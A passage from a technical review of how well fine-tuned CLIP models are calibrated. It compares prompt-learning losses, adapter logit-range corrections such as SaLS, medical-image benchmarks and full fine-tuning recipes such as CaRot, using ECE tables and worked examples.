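| Method | Added losses | Base accuracy | Base ECE | New accuracy | New ECE |
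|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | – | 69.21 | 3.79 | 74.92 | 4.65 |
| CoOp | None | 81.54 | 6.82 | 69.25 | 12.63 |
| CoOp | Margin and moment | 83.19 | 2.98 | 69.50 | 5.06 |
| CoOp | M-PFT | 82.97 | 2.94 | 72.68 | 4.75 |
| KgCoOp | None | 81.72 | 6.37 | 74.07 | 3.90 |
| KgCoOp | Margin and moment | 81.34 | 5.80 | 73.80 | 3.48 |
| KgCoOp | M-PFT | 81.70 | 5.94 | 74.10 | 3.72 |
| MaPLe | None | 82.41 | 3.29 | 75.64 | 6.18 |
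| MaPLe | Margin and moment | 82.75 | 2.78 | 75.62 | 4.48 |
| MaPLe | M-PFT | 82.38 | 2.80 | 76.10 | 4.08 |

CoOp gains most. Recovered accuracy could explain DOR's whole improvement on new classes, but the margin and moment losses cut CoOp's new-class ECE by 7.6 points while hardly changing its accuracy, so they must work mainly by lowering confidence. M-PFT also recovers 3.4 points of accuracy. Both versions of CoOp remain less accurate on new classes than zero-shot CLIP.

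KgCoOp, the clearest case of underconfidence on base classes, improves little. On Flowers102, its base-class ECE falls from 12.12% to 11.21% with the margin and moment losses and to 10.37% with M-PFT. M-PFT keeps KgCoOp's own penalty and adds to it. In tests by Wang and colleagues, a temperature fitted on base classes helped KgCoOp far more, roughly halving its base-class ECE.

Temperature scaling also calibrates CoOp about as well as the margin and moment losses do on base classes. Across all 11 datasets, Sharifdeen and colleagues report an ECE of 2.96% with temperature scaling and 2.93% with their losses. On new classes their losses do better, with an ECE of 4.79% compared with 9.45% for temperature scaling. The comparison isn't exact, because CoOp's accuracy differs between the uncorrected and temperature-scaled results. Temperature scaling doesn't change accuracy, so these results must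 come from different training runs.

Averaged over nine prompt-learning methods, M-PFT has a lower ECE than the margin and moment losses on new classes (3.86% against 4.21%) and a slightly higher one on base classes (3.85% against 3.73%). More than half of its lead on new classes comes from a single result, for the method MMRL on EuroSAT, where the margin and moment losses raised ECE from 8.96% to 23.83% and M-PFT lowered it to 6.34%.

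Both teams chose their weights using accuracy and ECE on three of the test datasets, including the new classes. The margin loss is more sensitive to its weight than M-PFT. Raising $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.2 increased average ECE on Caltech101, Food101 and DTD from 1.99% to 3.46% on base classes and from 5.66% to 8.53% on new ones. For M-PFT, anchoring weights between 0.5 and 3 all gave a new-class ECE of about 2% on Caltech101, Food101 and Flowers102.

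### What each loss contributes

Ahamed and colleagues tested M-PFT's losses separately on MaPLe. The figures are percentages averaged over the same ten datasets.

| Losses added to cross-entropy | Base accuracy | Base ECE | New accuracy | New ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.41 | 3.29 | 75.64 | 6.18 |
| Separation | 81.74 | 2.49 | 72.06 | 6.80 |
| Anchoring | 82.64 | 3.25 | 75.36 | 4.28 |
| Both | 82.38 | 2.80 | 76.10 | 4.08 |

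Separation improves calibration on base classes. Nearly half of that improvement comes from StanfordCars, where ECE fell from 7.25% to 3.60% at almost the same accuracy. Anchoring improves calibration on new classes, but adding it to separation loses some of the gain on base classes.

On new classes, separation alone seems to do harm more by lowering accuracy than by raising confidence. Accuracy fell by 3.6 points overall, with drops from 75.90% to 58.02% on EuroSAT and from 34.53% to 25.27% on FGVCAircraft, while ECE rose by only 0.6 points. If the model was overconfident in every confidence bin both with and without separation, its mean confidence must have fallen by about three points.

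In the corresponding test of the margin loss, Sharifdeen and colleagues report an average new-class ECE of 5.09% for MaPLe with the margin loss alone, but their figures for the ten datasets average 6.15%, the same as for MaPLe without it. The margin loss alone raised ECE from 11.67% to 15.76% on Flowers102 and lowered it from 11.68% to 6.01% on EuroSAT. Adding moment matching reduced the average to 4.48%. Replacing moment matching with a penalty on the absolute differences between tuned and original embeddings raised the average to 5.17%, and most of that increase came from DTD.

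M-PFT also blocks gradients from reaching the original embeddings during training. Ahamed and colleagues credit this with lowering base-class ECE from 3.12% to 2.80%, but the entire difference comes from EuroSAT, which has only 80 training images. If the original embeddings come from a frozen encoder and a hand-written prompt, there is nothing in them to train, so blocking their gradients should have no effect.

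### Can crowded embeddings cap confidence?

Ahamed and colleagues support their explanation of base-class underconfidence, embedding collapse, with a bound on how far the probabilities of two classes can differ. If the angle between the embeddings of classes *j* and *k* is $\theta$, then

$$\left|\log\frac{p_j}{p_k}\right| \le 2s\sin(\theta/2)$$

where $s$ is the logit scale. As the angle shrinks to zero, the two probabilities must become equal, however clear the image is. This is the same inequality that links text divergence to logit gaps, since the distance between two unit vectors is $2\sin(\theta/2)$.

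The bound is correct, but at CLIP's logit scale of 100 it matters only for nearly identical embeddings. With two classes, 90% confidence requires a log-ratio of $\log 9$, or about 2.2, and the bound rules this out only if the angle between the embeddings is below about 1.3 degrees (a cosine similarity above 0.9997). With more classes, the bound can rule out 90% confidence at somewhat larger angles. For the 51 base classes of Flowers102, the threshold would be about 3.5 degrees if the other 50 classes all lay at the same angle from the predicted class.

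Distances that Yao and colleagues measured on ImageNet imply that even KgCoOp moves a class embedding by roughly 4.4 degrees. Sharifdeen and colleagues found a median margin of about 5 logits for MaPLe trained with the margin loss. A margin that large requires an angle of at least 2.9 degrees between the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class. The actual angle is probably much larger, because an image embedding rarely points along the difference between two text embeddings. Two classes with a cosine similarity of 0.9 are 26 degrees apart, so the bound allows a gap of up to 45 logits between them, while the top two classes in the running example are 1 logit apart.

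A hard cap is therefore an unlikely cause of underconfidence, except perhaps for classes with almost interchangeable names. Pushing classes apart can still raise confidence by widening the gaps that images actually produce, as the improvement on StanfordCars suggests. But that improvement does not show that prompt learning had drawn the classes together.

### Do base classes crowd together or spread apart?

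In Wang and colleagues' text-divergence account, cross-entropy spreads the embeddings apart, which is the opposite of collapse. Wider spacing tends to raise confidence in both accounts, but they differ on whether ordinary prompt learning widens or narrows the spacing.

On UCF101, CoOp raised text divergence for both base and new classes, whereas embedding collapse would have lowered it. This result covers only one dataset, but it measures the change from zero-shot CLIP. Ahamed and colleagues provide less direct evidence. They relate angles to ECE across datasets and acknowledge that the correlation is weak for base classes. They also compare M-PFT with and without gradient blocking, which does not show how ordinary training changes the original spacing.

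The teams also report different calibration for CoOp on base classes, largely because their results differ on FGVCAircraft. Sharifdeen and colleagues add their losses to CoOp and get about the same calibration that Wang and colleagues report for plain CoOp.

Sharifdeen and colleagues report an ECE of 25.70% for CoOp on FGVCAircraft, but only 2.62% and 3.12% with the ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32 encoders. The high figure is also unlikely to reflect underconfidence. Accuracy was 35.23%, so an underconfident model with that ECE would have a mean confidence of about 10%, whereas zero-shot CLIP's was at least 24.7% on the same classes. CoOp was almost certainly overconfident on these classes, so the large improvement on them is not evidence that the new losses correct underconfidence.

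The averages in the results table also imply that mean confidence on base classes rose for CoOp, KgCoOp and MaPLe, consistent with the results of Wang and colleagues. Margins between the top two classes could still have narrowed on some datasets, as Sharifdeen and colleagues report, but the text-divergence account fits the evidence so far on CoOp better.

### Other encoders and shifted images

Ahamed and colleagues repeated the tests with SigLIP ViT-B/16. Its zero-shot ECE on the ten datasets is 4.64% for base classes and 3.22% for new classes. The table gives ECE in percent.

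| Method | Classes | No added loss | Margin and moment | M-PFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp | Base | 2.54 | 2.79 | 2.79 |
| CoOp | New | 6.94 | 7.35 | 4.87 |
| KgCoOp | Base | 3.33 | 3.49 | 3.24 |
| KgCoOp | New | 3.48 | 4.47 | 3.81 |
| MaPLe | Base | 2.56 | 1.67 | 1.95 |
| MaPLe | New | 4.66 | 3.33 | 3.49 |

The benefits are smaller and less consistent than with CLIP. Both methods help MaPLe, but neither improves CoOp on base classes or KgCoOp on new ones. For CoOp with the margin and moment losses, the higher average ECE on new classes comes from EuroSAT, where ECE rose from 16.90% to 25.63%. On the other nine datasets, the average fell from 5.8% to 5.3%.

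M-PFT lowered SigLIP's new-class ECE from 4.31% to 3.69% on average across nine prompt-learning methods, but zero-shot SigLIP was better calibrated and slightly more accurate on those classes. A user who needs only the new classes would do better to use SigLIP without prompt learning.

CoOp's results with smaller CLIP encoders look more like the main results. With ViT-B/32, new-class ECE fell from 10.13% to 5.82% with the margin and moment losses and to 4.70% with M-PFT. M-PFT also raised accuracy from 65.09% to 69.45%. Base-class ECE was already 3.15% and changed little.

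On the four ImageNet variants, MaPLe's average ECE fell from 3.19% to 2.82% with the margin and moment losses and to 2.03% with M-PFT. Part of M-PFT's reduction may come from higher accuracy, which rose from 53.35% to 58.77% on ImageNet-Sketch.

### Medical images

In *MVC-Bench*, Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues (2026) tested a related loss on retinal photographs, chest X-rays and microscope images of tissue. The benchmark includes four general CLIP encoders and four models trained on medical images. It compares calibration on the dataset used for tuning with calibration on other datasets of the same kind, and has no new classes.

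On retinal photographs, they found that models tuned with CoOp were underconfident and that most images had an average margin of at most 1 logit. The low-margin account fits these data well, but the comparison is between training losses and doesn't show whether margins were larger before tuning. Their new loss, multi-class margin regularization, again raises the mean margin and penalizes the variance, but it uses the gaps between the correct class and every other class, not just the closest one.

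With CLIP ViT-B/16 on retinal images, the two terms lowered ECE only when used together. ECE was 4.44% for plain CoOp, 5.45% with the mean term alone, 6.37% with the variance term alone and 3.43% with both. Accuracy was almost the same for plain CoOp and the full loss, which includes both terms. The full loss had the lowest ECE of the tested calibration methods in 10 of 12 combinations of model and image type.

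The two exceptions were the tissue models PLIP and QuiltNet, which tended to be overconfident. The new loss raised their ECE from 7.00% to 9.92% and from 6.21% to 8.55%. In the team's earlier tests on three tissue datasets, the margin and moment losses had lowered the average ECE of the same two models from 11.12% to 7.09%. The moment-matching term, which the new loss lacks, may explain the difference, but the experimental set-ups also differed.

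On shifted datasets, the new loss beat plain CoOp in eight of the 12 combinations. For CLIP ViT-B/16 on retinal images, ECE fell from 33.68% to 20.08%, which is still very high. For QuiltNet on retinal images, ECE rose from 15.42% to 23.72% and accuracy fell from 40.08% to 27.92%.

For the existing methods too, calibration on the tuning dataset was a poor predictor of calibration under such shifts. Sharifdeen and colleagues ranked seven of these methods by ECE on the tuning dataset and again on each shifted one. Across 30 comparisons, the average rank correlation was −0.06, and none of the correlations was positive and statistically significant. A hospital that chose a calibration method using only its own images would therefore have little reason to expect that method to be the best on images from elsewhere.

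## Few-shot adapters and the growth of the logit range

Adapters train faster than prompts because they don't have to run the text encoder at every step. In one comparison using 16 images per ImageNet class, CoOp took 14 hours and 40 minutes to train, while two adapters took 50 minutes and five minutes. Adapters also become overconfident on shifted images. Murugesan, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Calibration of Large Vision-Language Adapters*, attribute this to a growing logit range and correct it using the original CLIP's range. The correction helps in most of their tests. However, the logit range only loosely predicts confidence, and one of the adapters is overconfident largely because it has lost accuracy.

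### How three adapters change the logits

Gao, Geng and colleagues (2021), in *CLIP-Adapter*, put a small two-layer network $A$ after the image encoder and mix its output with the original image embedding:

$$v' = \alpha A(v) + (1-\alpha)\,v$$

With $\alpha = 0$, this is zero-shot CLIP. Apart from the rescaling of $v'$ to length one, each new logit is a weighted average of the original logit and the logit computed from the network's output. The best $\alpha$ was about 0.2 for general photographs such as ImageNet's and between 0.6 and 0.8 for textures and satellite images. On DTD, with a ResNet-50 encoder, accuracy was 40.72% at $\alpha = 0$, 54.59% at 0.2 and 66.06% at 0.6.

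TIP-Adapter, from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Tip-Adapter*, needs no training at all. It stores the embeddings of the labelled images in a cache and compares each test image with all of them. Every stored image adds to the logit of its own class:

$$z'_k = s\cos(v, t_k) + \alpha \sum_{i \in \text{class } k} e^{-\beta(1 - \cos(v, f_i))}$$

Here $f_i$ is a stored embedding, and $\beta$ controls how quickly a stored image's influence fades as its similarity to the test image falls. A second version, TIP-Adapter-F, fine-tunes the stored embeddings. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, it raised accuracy from 60.33% to 65.51%.

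The cache term is a sum, so it grows with the number of stored images. The running example has logits of 30, 29 and 27. We assume that $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 5$, and that the test image has a similarity of 0.8 to the stored images of the first class, 0.7 to those of the second and 0.6 to those of the third. With one stored image per class, confidence rises from 0.71 to 0.74. With 16 per class, the logits become 35.9, 32.6 and 29.2, and confidence rises to 0.96, even though the stored images are no more similar to the test image than before.

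TaskRes, by Yu, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Task Residual for Tuning Vision-Language Models*, leaves the image embedding alone and adds a trainable vector $x_k$ to each text embedding:

$$t'_k = t_k + \alpha x_k$$

The vectors start at zero, and $\alpha$ is 0.5 for every dataset except Flowers102, where it is 1. Each class has its own trainable vector, 1,000 in total on ImageNet, so training can move each class separately, unlike with CoOp's shared context vectors. An enhanced version first retrains the last layer of the text encoder on the task.

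TIP-Adapter has no stored images for a new class, and TaskRes has no trained vector for one, so it is natural to test these methods on unfamiliar images of classes they already cover.

All three also depend heavily on their settings. Gao and colleagues tried several values of $\alpha$ on each dataset and reported the best result. Silva-Rodríguez, Hajimiri and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Few-Shot Adaptation of Large Vision-Language Models*, object that a user with a few images per class has no data for such a search. When they applied one dataset's best settings to another, adapters fell as much as 21% behind a simple linear classifier that starts from CLIP's text embeddings. On shifted images, the adapters were typically less accurate than zero-shot CLIP. Murugesan and colleagues follow the same training benchmark, so their calibration results are for adapters that were not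 carefully tuned for each task.

### Logit norm or logit range?

Murugesan and colleagues argue that increases in confidence come from the range of the logits rather than their norm, and they support this with two propositions. An earlier account, developed for ordinary classifiers, held that cross-entropy training raises confidence by increasing the norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared logits.

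Adding the same positive number to all logits raises their norm (if no logit is negative) but leaves the probabilities unchanged. For example, adding 10 to the logits 30, 29 and 27 raises the norm from 49.7 to 67.0, while confidence stays at 0.71. Multiplying all logits by a number above one increases both their range and the confidence. Doubling the same logits widens the range from 3 to 6 and raises confidence to 0.88.

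But doubling the logits doubles both the norm and the range, so the second proposition gives no reason to prefer the range over the norm. The argument against the norm relies on the first proposition and on measurements. On the four ImageNet variants, adapted models had smaller norms, larger ranges and worse calibration than zero-shot CLIP.

The norm is a poor measure here because CLIP's logits are mostly large positive numbers. For $N$ classes,

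$$\lVert z \rVert^2 = N\,(\text{mean}^2 + \text{variance})$$

In the running example, the mean logit accounts for 99.8% of the squared norm but has no effect on the softmax. A fall in the norm may therefore mean only that images have become less similar to the class names on average. Murugesan and colleagues also tested TaskRes with ResNet-50 and a calibration method that normalizes the logits by their norm. ECE was 14.40%, compared with 11.25% for TaskRes without the method.

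Ruling out the norm does not show that the range is the cause. If the logits change from 30, 29 and 27 to 30, 29 and 20, the range more than triples, but confidence rises only from 0.71 to 0.73. If they change to 30, 28 and 27 instead, the range stays at 3, but confidence rises to 0.84. On ImageNet, the smallest logit belongs to the class, out of 1,000, that least resembles the image, and that class receives almost no probability. The range tracks confidence well only when all the gaps between logits grow in about the same proportion.

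### Three ways to restore the original range

Murugesan and colleagues propose three remedies, all of which use the original CLIP's logits for the same image. Let $z$ be the original logits, with range $R$, and $z'$ the adapted ones, with range $R'$. The basic operation stretches or shrinks the adapted logits so that their minimum and maximum match the original ones:

$$z''_k = \frac{R}{R'}\,\bigl(z'_k - \min_j z'_j\bigr) + \min_j z_j$$

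The first remedy, zero-shot normalization, applies this formula during training, just before computing the cross-entropy loss. The second is a penalty on any logit of a training image that lies outside the original interval:

$$L = L_{\text{ce}} + \lambda \sum_{i,k} \Bigl[\max\bigl(0,\, z'_{ik} - \max_j z_{ij}\bigr) + \max\bigl(0,\, \min_j z_{ij} - z'_{ik}\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The sum runs over training images $i$ and classes $k$, and $\lambda$ is 10. If the original logits are 30, 29 and 27 and the adapted ones are 30, 28 and 24, the last logit is 3 below the interval and adds 30 to the loss. The penalty controls confidence only imprecisely. Raising all three original logits by 2 also adds 30 to the loss, although it changes no probability. Changing them to 30, 28 and 27 raises confidence to 0.84 without adding any penalty.

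The third remedy, sample-adaptive logit scaling (SaLS), applies the formula to each test image without changing training. The two minimum terms shift all of an image's logits equally, so they cancel in the softmax. SaLS is therefore equivalent to dividing each image's logits by a separate temperature, $T = R'/R$. In the example, the adapted range is 6 and the original range is 3, so SaLS halves the logits from 30, 28 and 24 to 15, 14 and 12. Confidence falls from 0.88 to 0.71, which matches the zero-shot value because adaptation had doubled both gaps between the logits.

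SaLS requires no labels and cannot change a prediction. It also adds very little computation for adapters, since the original image embedding is already available and only has to be compared with the original text embeddings.

### Results on the ImageNet variants

Murugesan and colleagues trained each method on 16 images per ImageNet class. The table gives percentages for CLIP ViT-B/16, averaged over the four ImageNet variants. The linear classifier is initialized with CLIP's text embeddings, and TIP-Adapter is the fine-tuned version. The accuracies are for the uncorrected models.

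| Method | Accuracy | ECE, uncorrected | ECE, normalization | ECE, penalty | ECE, SaLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 57.15 | 4.78 | – | – | – |
| CLIP-Adapter | 50.61 | 7.82 | 12.53 | 6.38 | 4.38 |
| TIP-Adapter | 35.86 | 63.63 | 58.27 | 40.98 | 44.37 |
| TaskRes | 58.01 | 7.52 | 5.72 | 6.65 | 6.21 |
| Linear classifier | 53.58 | 12.93 | 7.08 | 10.89 | 8.81 |
| CoOp | 58.41 | 6.61 | 4.35 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
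| CoCoOp | 59.74 | 4.83 | 3.94 | 3.89 | 4.81 |

SaLS lowered the average for every method, though by only 0.02 points for CoCoOp. Murugesan and colleagues call it the best of the three remedies, but with this encoder it was best only for CLIP-Adapter. It did better with ResNet-50, where it cut ECE from 15.45% to 8.95% for CLIP-Adapter, from 19.04% to 8.13% for TIP-Adapter and from 11.25% to 9.03% for TaskRes.

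SaLS also helped when both the images and the class names were new. Murugesan and colleagues took the ViT-B/16 prompt that CoOp had learned on ImageNet and tested it on ten other datasets. SaLS lowered the average ECE from 6.48% to 4.45%, compared with 3.75% for zero-shot CLIP.

### What went wrong in each adapter

The averages combine different problems. TaskRes best fits the explanation based on widening logits. On ImageNet-Sketch, its accuracy was within 0.3 points of zero-shot CLIP's, but its ECE was 10.14%, compared with 4.76% for CLIP. On ImageNet-A, its accuracy was 0.9 points lower than CLIP's, and ECE rose from 8.41% to 14.42%. As with CoOp, higher confidence must explain most of these increases, and it may also explain why ECE fell from 3.56% to 0.78% on ImageNet-R.

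CLIP-Adapter lost 6.5 points of accuracy on average. Its accuracy and ECE imply a mean confidence of at most 58.4%, and zero-shot CLIP's was at least 52.4%, so confidence rose by at most 6.1 points. Lost accuracy therefore accounts for at least half of any increase in overconfidence. On ImageNet-R, confidence fell by at least five points, while accuracy fell by ten. SaLS can lower the adapter's confidence to match its lower accuracy, but a user would do better with zero-shot CLIP, which is more accurate and about as well calibrated.

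TIP-Adapter failed outright with ViT-B/16. On each of the four sets, its accuracy and ECE add up to more than 99%. This means it gave almost every image a confidence near 100%, unless it was also underconfident on many images, which is unlikely. A cache term that is too large could cause this. With ResNet-50, the same method was slightly more accurate than zero-shot CLIP, so the failure probably comes from the settings rather than from caching itself.

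This failure is also the clearest test of the range explanation. SaLS gave each image exactly the logit range it had in zero-shot CLIP, but ECE was still 44.37%. By the same reasoning as before, mean confidence was about 80%, compared with at most 62% for zero-shot CLIP.

For example, suppose a cache changes the logits from 30, 29 and 27 to 60, 33 and 30. SaLS divides the new logits by 10, which restores the original range of 3 and leaves the top class 2.7 and 3 above the others. Confidence is now 0.90, compared with 0.71 for the original logits, because the second class is almost as far behind the top class as the last one is.

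### When normalization hurts

Normalization during training raised CLIP-Adapter's average ECE from 7.82% to 12.53%. Murugesan and colleagues suggest that this method allows overfitting because it doesn't control the logit range before normalization. The formula makes this plausible. For example, adapted logits of 30, 28 and 24 and of 30, 29 and 27 both become 30, 29 and 27 after normalization, so the training loss does not favor either set. At test time, without normalization, the first set gives a confidence of 0.88 and the second gives 0.71.

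Normalization appears to have made CLIP-Adapter underconfident. ECE rose from 4.77% to 16.57% on ImageNetV2 and from 1.43% to 17.68% on ImageNet-R, but fell from 16.20% to 4.19% on ImageNet-A, where the plain adapter had been most overconfident. A general drop in confidence would have these effects. TaskRes and CoOp did not show this problem, and normalization gave the lowest average ECE for both.

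Murugesan and colleagues also tested whether an even smaller range would help by scaling the logits of ResNet-50 models to half and a quarter of the zero-shot range. ECE rose from 8.95% to 21.31% and then 31.51% for CLIP-Adapter, and from 7.82% to 24.44% and then 37.72% for CoOp. Halving the range is the same as applying a further temperature of 2, so accuracy stayed the same while confidence fell sharply. If CoOp was underconfident throughout, its average confidence at a quarter of the range was only about 3%.

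The zero-shot logit range is thus a far better target than half that range. Reducing the range to 10% or 20% below its zero-shot value might still help on some datasets, since ECE on ImageNet-A remained around 10% after SaLS for both CLIP-Adapter and CoOp with ViT-B/16.

### The cost of borrowed confidence

SaLS pulls confidence toward the zero-shot level, even when this worsens calibration. On ImageNet-R, it raised CoOp's ECE from 0.64% to 2.73% and CLIP-Adapter's from 1.43% to 2.53%, closer to zero-shot CLIP's 3.56%.

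SaLS could cause much more underconfidence on the task used for training, where adapters gain the most accuracy. CLIP-Adapter's accuracy on DTD rose by 25 points. If the zero-shot model's confidence matched its accuracy and SaLS fully restored that confidence, the adapted model would be underconfident by about 25 points. KgCoOp's penalty involves the same trade-off, but a smaller one. Murugesan and colleagues tested adapters only on shifted images, where none of the three gained more than a point with this encoder. A user with spare labelled images from the training task can avoid the problem on that task by fitting an ordinary temperature.

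The 2026 paper *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* proposes matching the entropy of the original prediction, which depends on all the probabilities, instead of the logit range. If the adapted prediction has lower entropy than the original, the method raises the temperature until the two entropies are equal. Otherwise it does nothing. For adapted logits of 30, 28 and 27, SaLS makes no correction because the range is still 3, but entropy matching applies a temperature of about 1.33, which lowers confidence from 0.84 to 0.75.

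The paper tests methods that adapt the model at test time without labels. One of them, TDA, uses a cache like TIP-Adapter's but fills it with test images and the classes the model predicts for them. On the four ImageNet variants, TDA's average ECE was 10.93%. SaLS reduced it to 9.33% and entropy matching to 5.59%.

A stronger correction does more harm where the original model's confidence is too low, as it is on Caltech101. DPE, another test-time method, raised accuracy on that dataset from 93.31% to 95.74% and lowered ECE from 5.07% to 1.69%. Entropy matching undid DPE's useful rise in confidence and brought ECE back up to 5.38%, while the milder SaLS correction lowered it to 0.92%.

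Shift-aware calibration can also raise confidence. In *Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested it under domain shift on five prompt-learning methods, but not on adapters. Average ECE fell from 4.22% to 3.27%. The drop was largest for KgCoOp (4.49% to 2.96%) and smallest for PromptSRC (4.10% to 3.89%).

Lv and colleagues also tracked MaPLe during training on StanfordCars. Accuracy on the training classes levelled off, but the logits kept moving away from the original CLIP's and ECE began to rise. They describe this evidence as illustrative rather than causal. Murugesan and colleagues trained their adapters for 300 epochs. If adapters behave the same way as MaPLe, stopping training earlier would prevent some of the overconfidence that SaLS corrects afterwards.

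## Full fine-tuning on ImageNet under distribution shift

The studies below update CLIP's encoders and train on all of ImageNet, about 1.3 million images, instead of the 16 per class used for prompts and adapters. ImageNet accuracy rises from 68% to more than 81%. On shifted images, the standard recipe barely changes accuracy but triples the calibration error. Newer recipes prevent most of this increase, mainly by training the model to match a slowly changing copy of itself.

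### Five recipes

Standard fine-tuning turns CLIP into an ordinary image classifier. The class text embeddings become the initial weights of a final layer. Cross-entropy training then updates that layer and the image encoder, without using the text encoder again.

LP-FT (linear probing, then fine-tuning) first trains a randomly initialized final layer with the encoder frozen, then trains both together. Training both from the start would let misleading gradients from the random layer distort useful features the encoder had already learned.

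FLYP keeps both encoders and the contrastive loss from CLIP's pre-training. It pairs each image with a prompt for its class, such as "a photo of a beagle", instead of a caption.

Lipsum-FT trains with cross-entropy plus a penalty on changes in how strongly each image matches random strings of text. Dynamic outlier regularization similarly ties the model to the original CLIP through text unrelated to the training classes.

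WiSE-FT works after training, by averaging the original weights $\theta_0$ with the fine-tuned weights $\theta_{\text{ft}}$:

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{ft}}$$

WiSE-FT produces a single model, so it takes no more compute to run than either of the two models it combines. It can be applied after any of the other fine-tuning recipes.

### Stable accuracy, higher confidence

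In *Towards Calibrated Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, Oh, Lim and colleagues (2023) compared these recipes with their own method, CaRot (calibrated robust fine-tuning). They trained CLIP ViT-B/16 for ten epochs and tested it on the four ImageNet variants and on ObjectNet, which contains photographs of household objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives percentages, and the last two columns are averages over the five shifted sets.

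| Method | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet ECE | Shifted accuracy | Shifted ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 68.33 | 5.70 | 58.39 | 7.36 |
| Standard | 81.53 | 8.84 | 57.50 | 21.86 |
| LP-FT | 82.47 | 5.05 | 59.92 | 14.68 |
| FLYP | 82.69 | 6.35 | 59.40 | 18.36 |
| Lipsum-FT | 83.30 | 3.84 | 61.04 | 9.14 |
| CaRot | 83.13 | 4.70 | 62.55 | 7.91 |

Overconfidence here comes mainly from higher confidence, whereas CoOp's overconfidence on new classes came mostly from lost accuracy. FLYP is one point more accurate than zero-shot CLIP on the shifted sets, but its calibration error is 11 points higher. Standard fine-tuning lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points. If that model is overconfident throughout, its mean confidence on shifted images is about 79%, compared with at most 66% for zero-shot CLIP.

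Standard fine-tuning harmed calibration most on ImageNet-A, where it had an ECE of 30.00% and an accuracy of 44.01%. On the drawings of ImageNet-Sketch, accuracy rose slightly, from 48.26% to 49.11%, while ECE rose from 8.50% to 25.44%. ImageNet-R is the main exception to the pattern of stable accuracy. Accuracy there fell by 7.6 points, and ECE rose from 5.41% to 11.64%.

Measuring calibration on ImageNet alone would not reveal the miscalibration under distribution shift, because FLYP's ECE on ImageNet is within a point of zero-shot CLIP's, and LP-FT's is lower.

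The effect of fine-tuning also depends on the size of the encoder. With the larger ViT-L/14, CaRot raised accuracy on the shifted sets from zero-shot CLIP's 70.93% to 74.13%, and ECE from 7.11% to 7.37%. With ResNet-50, it raised accuracy by only 0.2 points and ECE from 9.55% to 17.14%, so a user who expects mostly shifted images would do better not to fine-tune that encoder.

### Temperature scaling and weight averaging

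Oh and colleagues also tried two simple corrections. They fitted a temperature on ImageNet for each method, and separately applied WiSE-FT with $\alpha$ chosen to minimize ImageNet ECE. The table shows average ECE in percent on the five shifted sets.

| Method | No correction | Temperature scaling | WiSE-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 21.86 | 12.59 | 12.09 |
| LP-FT | 14.68 | 9.79 | 13.95 |
| FLYP | 18.36 | 12.17 | 15.30 |
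| Lipsum-FT | 9.14 | 9.98 | – |
| CaRot | 7.91 | 9.31 | 7.91 |

Temperature scaling considerably improves the calibration of the three most overconfident models, because they are overconfident on both ImageNet and the shifted sets. It makes CaRot's calibration worse overall, lowering ECE from 4.70% to 4.01% on ImageNet and from 5.75% to 4.37% on ImageNet-R, but raising it from 12.40% to 15.20% on ImageNet-A. A general increase in confidence would have these effects, so CaRot is probably underconfident on ImageNet, much as KgCoOp is on its base classes.

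CaRot's lead over LP-FT also shrinks from 6.8 points to 0.5 after both models are temperature-scaled on ImageNet. Much of CaRot's advantage therefore comes from its overall level of confidence, which happens to suit shifted images better than the level that results from temperature scaling on ImageNet.

Besides lowering confidence, WiSE-FT raised the accuracy of standard fine-tuning under distribution shift from 57.50% to 62.36%, about the same as CaRot's, and slightly raised ImageNet accuracy. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) lists an average accuracy of 64.4% for WiSE-FT on the four ImageNet variants, against 64.0% for CaRot in the tests by Oh and colleagues. Weight averaging is competitive on accuracy, but its calibration remains clearly worse than CaRot's.

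In the WiSE-FT experiment, FLYP's ECE on ImageNet rose from 6.35% to 7.73%. This is odd because Oh and colleagues chose $\alpha$ to minimize this ECE, and $\alpha = 1$ would have left it unchanged. Their search may not have included $\alpha = 1$.

### How CaRot trains the model

CaRot adds two terms to FLYP's contrastive loss. For a batch of $B$ images and their prompts, let $z_{ij}$ be the logit for image $i$ and prompt $j$. The contrastive loss is

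$$L_{\text{con}} = -\frac{1}{2B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\left[\log\frac{e^{z_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{z_{ij}}} + \log\frac{e^{z_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{z_{ji}}}\right]$$

The first part matches images to prompts, and the second matches prompts to images.

The second term applies to the matrix $W$ that projects the image encoder's features into the space shared with text:

$$L_{\text{orth}} = \lVert W^\top W - I \rVert_F^2$$

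The penalty is zero when the columns of $W$ have length one and are at right angles to each other. A matrix that doubles one feature and halves another has a penalty of $(4-1)^2 + (0.25-1)^2$, or about 9.6. The penalty should keep the image embeddings from collapsing onto a few dominant directions.

The third term is self-distillation. CaRot keeps a second copy of the model, the teacher, and trains the student to reproduce the teacher's probabilities:

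$$L_{\text{dist}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\left[\text{KL}(q_i \,\Vert\, p_i) + \text{KL}(\tilde q_i \,\Vert\, \tilde p_i)\right]$$

Here $q_i$ and $p_i$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities over prompts for image $i$, and $\tilde{q}_i$ and $\tilde{p}_i$ are their probabilities over images for prompt $i$. The full loss is $L_{\text{con}} + 0.2\,L_{\text{orth}} + 1.5\,L_{\text{dist}}$.

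The teacher starts as the original CLIP. Every 500 steps, its weights $\psi$ move toward the student's weights $\theta$:

$$\psi \leftarrow 0.9\,\psi + 0.1\,\theta$$

The factor of 0.9 is lower early in training. This kind of average is called an exponential moving average.

Distillation limits confidence by softening the training target. With the weights above, if the model could fit each image freely, the best probability for the correct prompt would be

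$$p = \frac{1 + 3q}{4}$$

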